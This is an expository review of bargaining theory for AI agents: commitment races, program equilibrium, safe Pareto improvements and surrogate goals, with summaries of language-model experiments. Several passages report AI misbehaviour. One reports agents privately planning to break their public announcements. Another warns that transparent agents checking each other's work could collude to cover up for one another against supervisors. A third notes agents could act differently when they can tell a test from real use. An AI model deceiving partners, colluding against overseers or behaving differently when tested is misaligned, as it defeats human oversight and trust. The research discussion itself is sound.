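In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which groups form in 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now old models. Each group's value depended on its members' combined skills, minus a coordination penalty that grew with the group's size. They counted a result as stable if no single agent would rather move to another group or work alone. A prompt that led the agents through five steps of reasoning about groups produced stable results in 73.2% of cases, compared with 58.4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% for a standard prompt.

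That measure leaves out the problem in majority division, where two agents move together. The study also assumed that each group splits its value equally, so the agents had no shares to bargain over. In the glove game, an equal split would give A 1/2 and remove the competition between B and C that makes A strong.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allowed much freer deals. Players negotiate in private while racing to complete secret objectives in a game of conquest. Over more than 1,100 games, some with human players, language-model agents accepted 67.6% of deals without a counter-offer, compared with 56.3% for people. The agents were also more reliable partners. Prompts based on these differences raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, so negotiating skill matters in this game. But winning also depends on conquest, so it is hard to tell how well the agents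 chose their allies or divided the gains. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) has agents simulate Belgian coalition talks and compares their agreement with the one the real parties adopted. This comparison tests realism, but agents might still abandon a realistic agreement for a better offer.

None of these experiments has agents repeatedly overturn one another's divisions of a fixed sum, so they don't show whether language models would cycle as in majority division or settle on a convention.

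### Agenda, votes and contacts

We can use Ali's payoffs to compare the effects of skill and rules. Suppose each agent votes for any plan that beats its fallback, and whoever controls the ballot offers the plan that is best for itself among those that will pass. The payoffs below are for the proposer, the requester and the third agent, in that order.

| Who controls the ballot | Majority rule | Unanimity |
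|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 77, 33, 71 | 57, 47, 50 |
| Requester | 51, 58, 60 | 51, 58, 60 |
| Third agent | 77, 33, 71 | 51, 58, 60 |

If the original proposer controls the ballot, changing from majority rule to unanimity raises the requester's payoff from 33 to 47. Giving the requester control of the ballot under unanimity raises it to 58. Replacing the blundering proposer with a perfect one under unanimity raises the requester's payoff only from 42 to 47. The requester's own skill has little effect on its payoff, since it already asks for the right plan and votes correctly.

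How often each agent may propose can matter as much as who goes first. Ambrus and Lu (2013) study players who get chances to make offers at random times before a distant deadline. In games where a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, changing how often each player gets these chances can produce any division in the core and none outside it. A platform that gives one agent more chances to propose therefore influences the division, even if all agents vote under the same rules.

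Restricting who may talk to whom affects both the total gains from a bargain and how they are divided. Lee finds in *Multilateral Bargaining in Networks* that inefficient outcomes are widespread when players can bargain only with their neighbours in a network. A principal may still want a restriction. Abreu and Manea (2024) show in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* that a seller with enough goods for every buyer may gain by committing to leave one out, as long as it stays free to decide which. For the owner of the left glove, a channel on which both buyers hear the price is worth up to twice as much as a private telephone line, and better negotiating skill could not raise the agent's share above what the open channel provides.

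## Deciding what the agent may commit to and reveal

An open channel strengthens a seller by limiting what the buyers can hold out for. An agent can also gain by limiting its own choices. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator who plainly can't back down forces the other side to either concede or get nothing.

In Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window has committed to daring. If the other driver sees this in time, their best reply is to swerve, and the first driver gets 5.

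Suppose each agent must decide whether to commit before it can learn whether the other has committed, and that both will swerve if neither commits. An agent that waits can still swerve if the other has committed, so this decision is another game of Chicken with the same payoffs. Committing is better only if the chance that the other has committed is below 1/6, the same threshold as for daring in the original game. If each agent puts that chance at 10%, it expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and both get −9.

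Being able to commit helps an agent if it is the only one that can, or if it commits first. If both agents can commit and each does so with probability 1/6, their average payoff is 2.67, less than the 3 they would get if neither could commit.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this incentive could push advanced AI systems into binding themselves too soon. The argument runs as follows:

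1. Some agents choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake.
2. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.
3. "First" refers to what an agent knows, not to clock time. An agent that studies its counterpart may discover a commitment, and from then on its best reply is to submit. Further thought can therefore cost it bargaining power.
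4. Each agent then has a reason to bind itself before it has thought carefully about its counterpart, or about which commitments are wise.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash division as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. In the computing example, B would punish A for asking for 6⅔ hours, and A would punish B for asking for five. With simple demands, the agents lost ten hours of computing to this disagreement. They could lose much more if they have committed to punishment.

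One objection is that capable agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit early, when they know less than they will later. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people can't bind themselves at will, while software may be able to by changing its own code, and some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

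The third step seems the weakest, because it applies only to an agent that always makes the best reply to whatever it learns. An agent with a policy of not rewarding commitments meant to exploit it can study its counterpart safely, and a counterpart that expects this has no reason to rush to commit. But the policy is itself an early commitment, and keeping it means crashing at least some of the time when the other driver has no steering wheel, as with the randomised refusals of unfair offers.

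*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed a simpler defence, in which an agent doesn't simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the solution could stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

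Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period. Agents announce commitments that don't yet bind them. When the period ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and may make that choice depend on what the others decide. Two drivers who have both announced Dare would then learn of the conflict before they crash. They would still have to settle who withdraws, perhaps by tossing a coin, which would give each an average payoff of 3. Somebody would also have to stop agents from binding themselves outside the system.

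A commitment can instead depend on what the other side does. If one driver commits to swerve when the other swerves and dare when the other dares, the other does best to swerve, and both get 3. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts and price matching as familiar examples. In a contract, each party's commitment to honour the terms depends on the other's. Shops that promise to match any competitor's lower price have no reason to undercut one another, so they can all charge the monopoly price, which benefits them but harms their customers.

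### A small chance of stubbornness

An agent may benefit from looking committed even if it isn't. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analysed this in 2000 with a model in which two players divide a fixed sum. Each player is probably rational, but there is a small chance that it is stubborn, always demanding the same share and never accepting less. A rational player can imitate a stubborn one, so bargaining becomes a waiting contest that ends when one player concedes.

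Suppose stubborn players demand 0.6, so a player gets 0.4 by conceding and 0.6 by outlasting the other. In equilibrium, rational players concede at random moments, at rates that keep the other side indifferent between conceding and waiting. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Both players must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn, because a rational player that knew this would concede at once.

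Now suppose the players are equally patient, but the first is stubborn with probability 1% and the second with probability 0.1%. Their reputations grow at the same rate, so the second can catch up only by conceding at the start with probability 0.9. A rational first player therefore expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a rational second player expects 0.4. Being less patient has the same effect as having a weaker reputation. If both players are stubborn with probability 1% but the second discounts the future twice as fast, the second again concedes at the start with probability 0.9.

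When players might stubbornly insist on any of many different demands, and the chance of each is tiny, the division depends only on the players' patience, not on who makes offers or when. A player that discounts half as fast as its opponent gets two-thirds, the same share as with rapid alternating offers.

To use this result, a designer must know which stubborn demands the other side considers possible, how likely it thinks each one is, and how patient both principals are. The other side must know the same things. If each player believes it has the better reputation, both will wait for the other to concede. The wait can also be long. With 1% reputations on both sides, demands of 0.6 and discount rates of 5% a year, it could last up to 46 years unless a risk of breakdown hurries the players.

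The model takes the chance of stubbornness as given, but principals choose their agents. In the example, a better reputation raises a player's expected share from 0.4 to 0.58. This gives principals a reason to deploy agents that really are stubborn, but two such agents never agree.

### Programs that read each other

If two drivers each commit to copying the other, their commitments are circular, because both swerving and both daring would satisfy them. Research on program games shows how software could resolve such circles. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers principals who each submit a program instead of an action. Each program can read the others' text before it chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per principal, where no principal gains by being the only one to switch.

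In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both principals submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each principal gets 3. If one principal switches to a different program, the other's program defects, so the principal who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played once and nobody has a reputation to protect.

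The programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change the program's behaviour. Two firms that implemented the same strategy in different code would therefore always defect against each other.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

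Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The proof system can itself verify this reasoning. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. So S has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate. This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

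FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when defecting would have earned it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

A real program has to stop searching at some point, and its default action then matters a great deal. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare a strict program, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, with a lenient one, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. These are the row program's and column program's payoffs when both can search through long enough proofs:

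| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Lenient | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Because the programs are mirror images, Löb's theorem implies that two lenient programs each prove the other will defect, so both defect. When a strict program meets a lenient one, the symmetry implies that they choose opposite actions. The strict program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the lenient one cooperates. A lenient program, which gives the other side the benefit of the doubt, therefore does worse than a strict one against both kinds of opponent.

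Another approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other would never finish, but *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average, the last program cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. A principal who submits an unconditional defector against this program gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

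Simulation works on programs that are too complicated for proofs, but with three players it may never end. Each program then has two others to simulate, so every program run starts 1.8 more on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels of simulation remain. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some equilibria that are possible in Tennenholtz's setting.

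### More equilibria to choose from

Tennenholtz also proved the folk theorem for program games. Any payoffs that the players could get from some choice of strategies can arise in a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. In Chicken, a driver can always secure 1 by swerving, so mutual swerving, which gives each driver 3, becomes an equilibrium. The two lopsided outcomes, 5 and 1 or 1 and 5, remain equilibria.

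Transparency gives even the players of the prisoner's dilemma something to bargain over. Suppose both submit a program under which, if the texts match, Row cooperates and Column tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. Row then averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1, so this is also an equilibrium, as are many others between it and equal cooperation. Reading each other's code lets the players escape the original game's single equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which of the better outcomes they should choose.

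*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how programs that can read each other can still fail to agree. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal might expect the other's program to demand its own favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists. The best reply is then a program that always insists, and if both principals reason this way, they never meet. The failure is possible because each principal chooses a program without knowing what the other will submit.

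Some evidence suggests that competition would favour good equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. They found equilibria with full cooperation, an equilibrium with partial cooperation that gives each player 1.5, and equilibria with no cooperation. They then simulated populations in which programs that score higher become more common, and every population they started at random ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% did. But full cooperation is equally good for both sides, so these simulations didn't test the choice the two assistants face, between conventions that favour different players.

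### Language models in program games

Program games were almost entirely theoretical until language models could read and write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models read them. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had uninformative class names, and 84% when every name was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator is easier than predicting how it treats another program that is reading its code.

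The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

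Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate evolution. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they first seem. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to code. A single-round match would be a better test of whether language models can use transparency to cooperate.

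Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to improve such programs. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it based on its payoffs and on tests for programming errors. They report success in several small coordination games and a cooperative task in which agents gather food on a grid. These tasks involve less conflict than a negotiation over shares.

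Most deployed agents will exchange messages instead of code, and their messages are not reliable commitments. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games in groups over ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the agent had privately planned to break. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

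Some models also treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, which led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In Chicken, an agent that treats every announcement of "Dare" as binding will swerve even when its counterpart is bluffing.

### Verifying a neural network's commitments

The programs in these theorems are hard to analyse even though they are only a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics, most of it written by language models, to build their framework and work out how small programs play against each other. The outcomes of some pairings still depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers with no readable structure, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove much about what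 such a network will do.

Testing is easier but provides a weaker guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the pure equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A counterpart that sees only an agent's answers to test questions faces this problem, because the agent could behave differently on any other question. Testing helps only if the agent can't tell a test from a real negotiation.

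Partial information can still be useful when it reveals something about behaviour. In simulations, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program learned about its opponent, and more information generally led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a warning, because developers sometimes use AI agents to check one another's work, and agents that cooperate could cover up for each other. Transparency that helps two agents trade could therefore also help them collude against their supervisors.

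Simulation requires no proofs, since a counterpart can run a network without understanding it. But the principal has to hand over a working copy, and the counterpart has to trust that the copy is the agent it will face. The copy also reveals private information. If a buyer can run the seller's agent as often as it likes, it can find the lowest price the agent will accept and offer that.

A more practical approach is to keep the commitment outside the network, in a short program that anyone can read. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, blockchain programs that can carry out transactions depending on what other contracts do. Suppose each player of the prisoner's dilemma deposits 3 with such a contract and loses the deposit if it defects. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 5 − 3 = 2, while cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − 3 = −2, while cooperating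 yields 0. Both players therefore do best to cooperate, and neither needs to know anything about the other's network. However, the contract must be able to detect a defection, which is simple for a missed payment but much harder for a promise to share all relevant information or to stop looking for a better deal.

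## Agreeing on a safer game before bargaining

Two principals can easily agree on a contract that enforces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because both know that their agents would otherwise defect. In Chicken, the principals may not know how their agents would play, or they may disagree about it. They then have no shared way to tell whether a compromise is better than no contract.

Suppose someone proposes a coin toss to decide which driver dares and which swerves, for an average payoff of 3 each. The first driver's principal thinks the other driver is 90% likely to swerve, so it expects daring to earn 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 and rejects the coin toss. If the second principal is equally confident that the first driver will swerve, it rejects the coin toss too, both drivers dare, and each gets −9. Asking the principals what they expect doesn't help much, because each has a reason to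 claim it expects its own favourite outcome.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this question. It is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off, and sometimes better off, no matter how they would have played the original.

### A dispute without armies

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to act for it, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, which leaves this game:

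| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. If neither had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that each would get 1 if both demanded the desert.

The parliaments can tell their commissions to raise no army, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same table as before and should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now make competing demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise the result is unchanged. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since an unarmed country would be easy to invade.

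The parliaments don't have to estimate the chance of war. If the commissions would have played the mixed equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would have avoided war anyway, the instructions make neither country worse off.

### A token game for Chicken

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a more flexible method called a token game. The agents first choose moves that have no consequences of their own, for instance by writing them down and revealing them at the same time. The principals have already committed to what will happen in the real game for each combination of these moves.

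In their example, the second driver in Chicken has an extra action, Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0 whatever the first driver does. Swerving is always better for the second driver than conceding, so a rational second driver never concedes. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. The principals can use this outcome if the first driver pays the second afterwards.

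| Token moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the drivers produce the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, and both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second driver concedes, and the first pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second driver concedes, and the first pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second driver concedes, and the first pays 4 |

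Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the change doesn't affect which move is better for a driver. If the other driver dares with probability p, daring now earns 5 − 7p and swerving earns 4 − p, so daring is better when p is below 1/6, as in the original game.

The principal that rejected the coin toss expected 3.6 from the original game and expects 3.6/2 + 2.5 = 4.3 from the token game, so it accepts. The other principal accepts for the same reason. If both drivers then dare, each gets −2 on average instead of −9. A principal that was certain of getting 5 in the original game would also expect 5 from the token game.

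The token game still includes some crashes because, without a penalty for daring together, both drivers would have more reason to dare, and no one could say that the new game would go as the old one would have.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument for the token game assumes that agents never play strictly dominated actions, that they play games with the same structure in the same way, and that their principals can make credible commitments.

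If the second driver would sometimes have conceded by mistake, the first driver would sometimes have received 8. The token game never gives the first driver more than 5, so switching to it would no longer be safe. Strong models may be reliable enough for this assumption to hold, but weaker ones, such as the two that signed most of the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study, are not.

Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. An agent that maximises its expected payoff will play both games alike if its beliefs about the other player stay the same. But those beliefs may depend on the names of the actions, since De Marzo's agents behaved differently when the options were called "yes" and "no". A model might also be more willing to write "Dare" on a slip of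 paper than to drive at another car. Nobody seems to have tested whether language models play a game and its token version alike, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

The commitments also have to hold when a player would gain by breaking them. Once the second driver has conceded, the first holds 8 and would rather not pay. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely only on promises whose breach anyone watching the game can detect, such as a promise not to use a certain action. Conceding and paying are both visible, so deposits held by a smart contract could enforce them. The random choice after two Dares needs a source of randomness that both sides can check. The commissions' instructions are harder to verify, because someone watching a single dispute can't tell whether a commission treated an unarmed clash as a war.

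Someone other than the players can use the same reasoning. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play and compares the games using assumptions about how outcomes in one correspond to outcomes in another. The operator of a trading platform is in roughly this position.

### When a safer game exists

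A token game must apply the same rescaling to all of a player's payoffs, which limits what it can improve. If two different payoffs must stay the same, the rescaling cannot change any of the others either.

When principals can transfer payoffs to each other, the fixed outcomes are those with the largest total, since nobody can gain there without someone else losing. In ordinary Chicken, three of the four outcomes have the largest total, 6, and each driver gets a different payoff in each of them. So no token game with transfers improves on ordinary Chicken. In the version with Concede, the largest total is 8 and rational drivers never reach it, so there is room to improve every outcome.

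Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider a lopsided version of Chicken in which the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while the other swerves. That outcome alone now has the largest total, 7. The first driver's other payoffs can each move a fifth of the way towards 6, so −9 becomes −6, 1 becomes 2 and 3 becomes 3.6. The second driver's payoffs can't change.

The assumption about structure may fail in this example if both agents follow the utilitarian rule and choose the equilibrium with the larger total payoff. In the original game, they choose the equilibrium in which the first driver dares, because its total is 7 and the other's is 6. In the new game both totals are 7, so the rule no longer determines who should dare, and they might crash. Improvements of this kind are safe only for agents that don't compare one player's payoffs with another's, but many ideas of fairness involve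 such comparisons.

Principals who can't make transfers may still be able to destroy some of their own payoff, which economists call burning money. Suppose the agents would reach an outcome worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second, and the principals want to raise the first player's payoff to 5 without changing the second's. If the only outcome that gives the first player 5 also gives the second player 5, the second player can commit to burning its 5. When a two-player game has no token improvement without burning, burning can help only one player.

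An outside party can make an improvement possible even in ordinary Chicken. The drivers commit to swerving whatever their token moves are, and to making payments that leave each with the payoff the token moves would have given it. Any surplus goes to the outside party, who has bought the right to it. If both drivers choose Dare as their token move, each pays the buyer 12 and ends up with 3 − 12 = −9. The buyer gets nothing from any other combination. A buyer who expects each driver to choose Dare with probability 1/6 values this right at 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers share that price and keep it whatever happens, which raises each one's average payoff from 2.67 to 3.

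This works like insurance in reverse, because the drivers receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. The buyer must be unable to influence the drivers, since it profits when both choose Dare. The drivers also mustn't learn the price before they play, because it would reveal what the buyer expects. Under these conditions, an improvement exists for nearly every game in which the total payoff can vary. The analysis also assumes that players can always pay what they owe, which may be unrealistic for the outcomes that matter most.

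Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs to find out how often the other methods work. Each player had between three and nine actions. The table gives percentages of all games.

| What the principals can commit to | Some improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and have the same favourite | Both can gain but have different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
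| One agreed outcome | 7.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| New instructions, as for the commissions | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with transfers | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

In 71% of the games that transfers improve, only one player can gain, and the other has no reason to object or to take part. The advantage of transfers over the other methods is therefore smaller than it looks. Both players can gain in about 13% of games with transfers and about 8% without them. Actual negotiations don't have random payoffs, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often a designer will find an improvement.

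Assuming that agents also avoid actions dominated by a random mixture of other actions makes improvements 11% to 54% more common, depending on the method, but this is a stronger assumption about the agents' rationality. Finding an improvement is computationally easy for token games, but Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that it is NP-complete for new instructions, so no known method is efficient in every case.

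### Principals who do have expectations

The commissions' parliaments couldn't or wouldn't put probabilities on what their commissions would do. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether principals who do have such probabilities, and who submit programs that can read each other, would still choose a safe improvement. The two principals whose assistants never agreed on a meeting slot could avoid that failure by adding a renegotiation step to their programs:

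1. The program checks whether the other program can also renegotiate.
2. If it can, the program works out what both original programs would have done.
3. If both programs name the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Here, they could both name slot 3, which is worth 1 to each principal.
4. Otherwise, the program does what it would have done without the extra step.

A principal might worry that being willing to renegotiate would encourage the other side to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the principals are certain this won't happen. Under that assumption, adding a renegotiation step never lowers a principal's expected payoff.

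The two programs might still specify different improvements. In an extended version, each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, principals lose nothing by using programs that guarantee each of them at least its worst payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the meeting example that payoff is 1, the same as a principal gets by giving way. It is also 1 in Chicken, so two drivers who both insisted on daring would each get at least 1 instead of −9.

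The guarantee works because each principal adds only a limited fallback to what it accepts. The fallback never gives the other side more than that side's worst Pareto-optimal payoff, unless that side was already getting more. The other side therefore has no reason to reject better deals to reach the fallback, as it might if the fallback were more generous.

For the same reason, the theorem can't guarantee more. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each principal an average of 2, but some beliefs would lead both principals to hold out and end up with 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs exist whenever the players' interests conflict in this way, even if the programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

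Much depends on the assumption about bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, lists it among the points that need further study. In its research agenda, the group also acknowledges that the published algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. Each program also has to verify how the other would have responded to a different program.

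### Redirecting a threat

Some improvements require only one principal to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's principal can forbid theft and tell the robot to choose between projects as it would have under tight control. The second robot then does best to allow free access. The separate disagreement about which project the robots should work on can remain unsettled.

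A surrogate goal uses this approach against threats. Tobias Baumann wrote about the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Bob, a business owner whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

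Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to threats, but Alice would then lose bargaining power and might resist. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how much her threat is worth. A surrogate goal avoids both problems because it leaves the agent's chance of giving in unchanged.

If the two goals are exactly equal, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to buying advertisements. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat to advertise. But if Alice hasn't understood the arrangement and makes that threat, the agent is more likely to refuse, and Bob is more likely to suffer the advertisements.

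### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model either gives in or refuses, and the researchers estimated how often it gives in from 20 answers per threat. They compared four methods:

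- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer surrogate threats as it previously answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation.
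- A variant of the three-step procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model might be less likely to give in to a threat if its input showed that the threat was harmless. In the last step, the input presents the threat as an ordinary one.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse, and it also altered responses to ordinary threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged.

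A surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent when nobody is threatening it. For example, Bob doesn't want his agent to campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which the agent could prevent money from burning but faced no threat. The three-step procedure changed choices by about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5% when the model could reason before answering and by over 10% when it couldn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. On tests of general ability, the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4. The other methods had little or no effect.

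Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because of its smaller side effects. However, the comparison with fine-tuning is limited because they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced answers for just 55 of 101 scenarios.

The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations behind current systems. Newer models would probably follow the three steps more reliably, but they might also respond to threats differently to begin with. In preliminary tests, some of the old models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before the experiment could measure anything.

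Even a small difference in how Bob's agent responds to the two threats may give Alice a reason not to switch. If the agent gives in to 50% of ordinary threats but only 47% of threats to burn money, she still does better with the ordinary threat to advertise. No threatener in the experiment could choose between the two threats, so it tested the agent's consistency but not whether threateners would switch.

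### Harder bargaining and competing improvements

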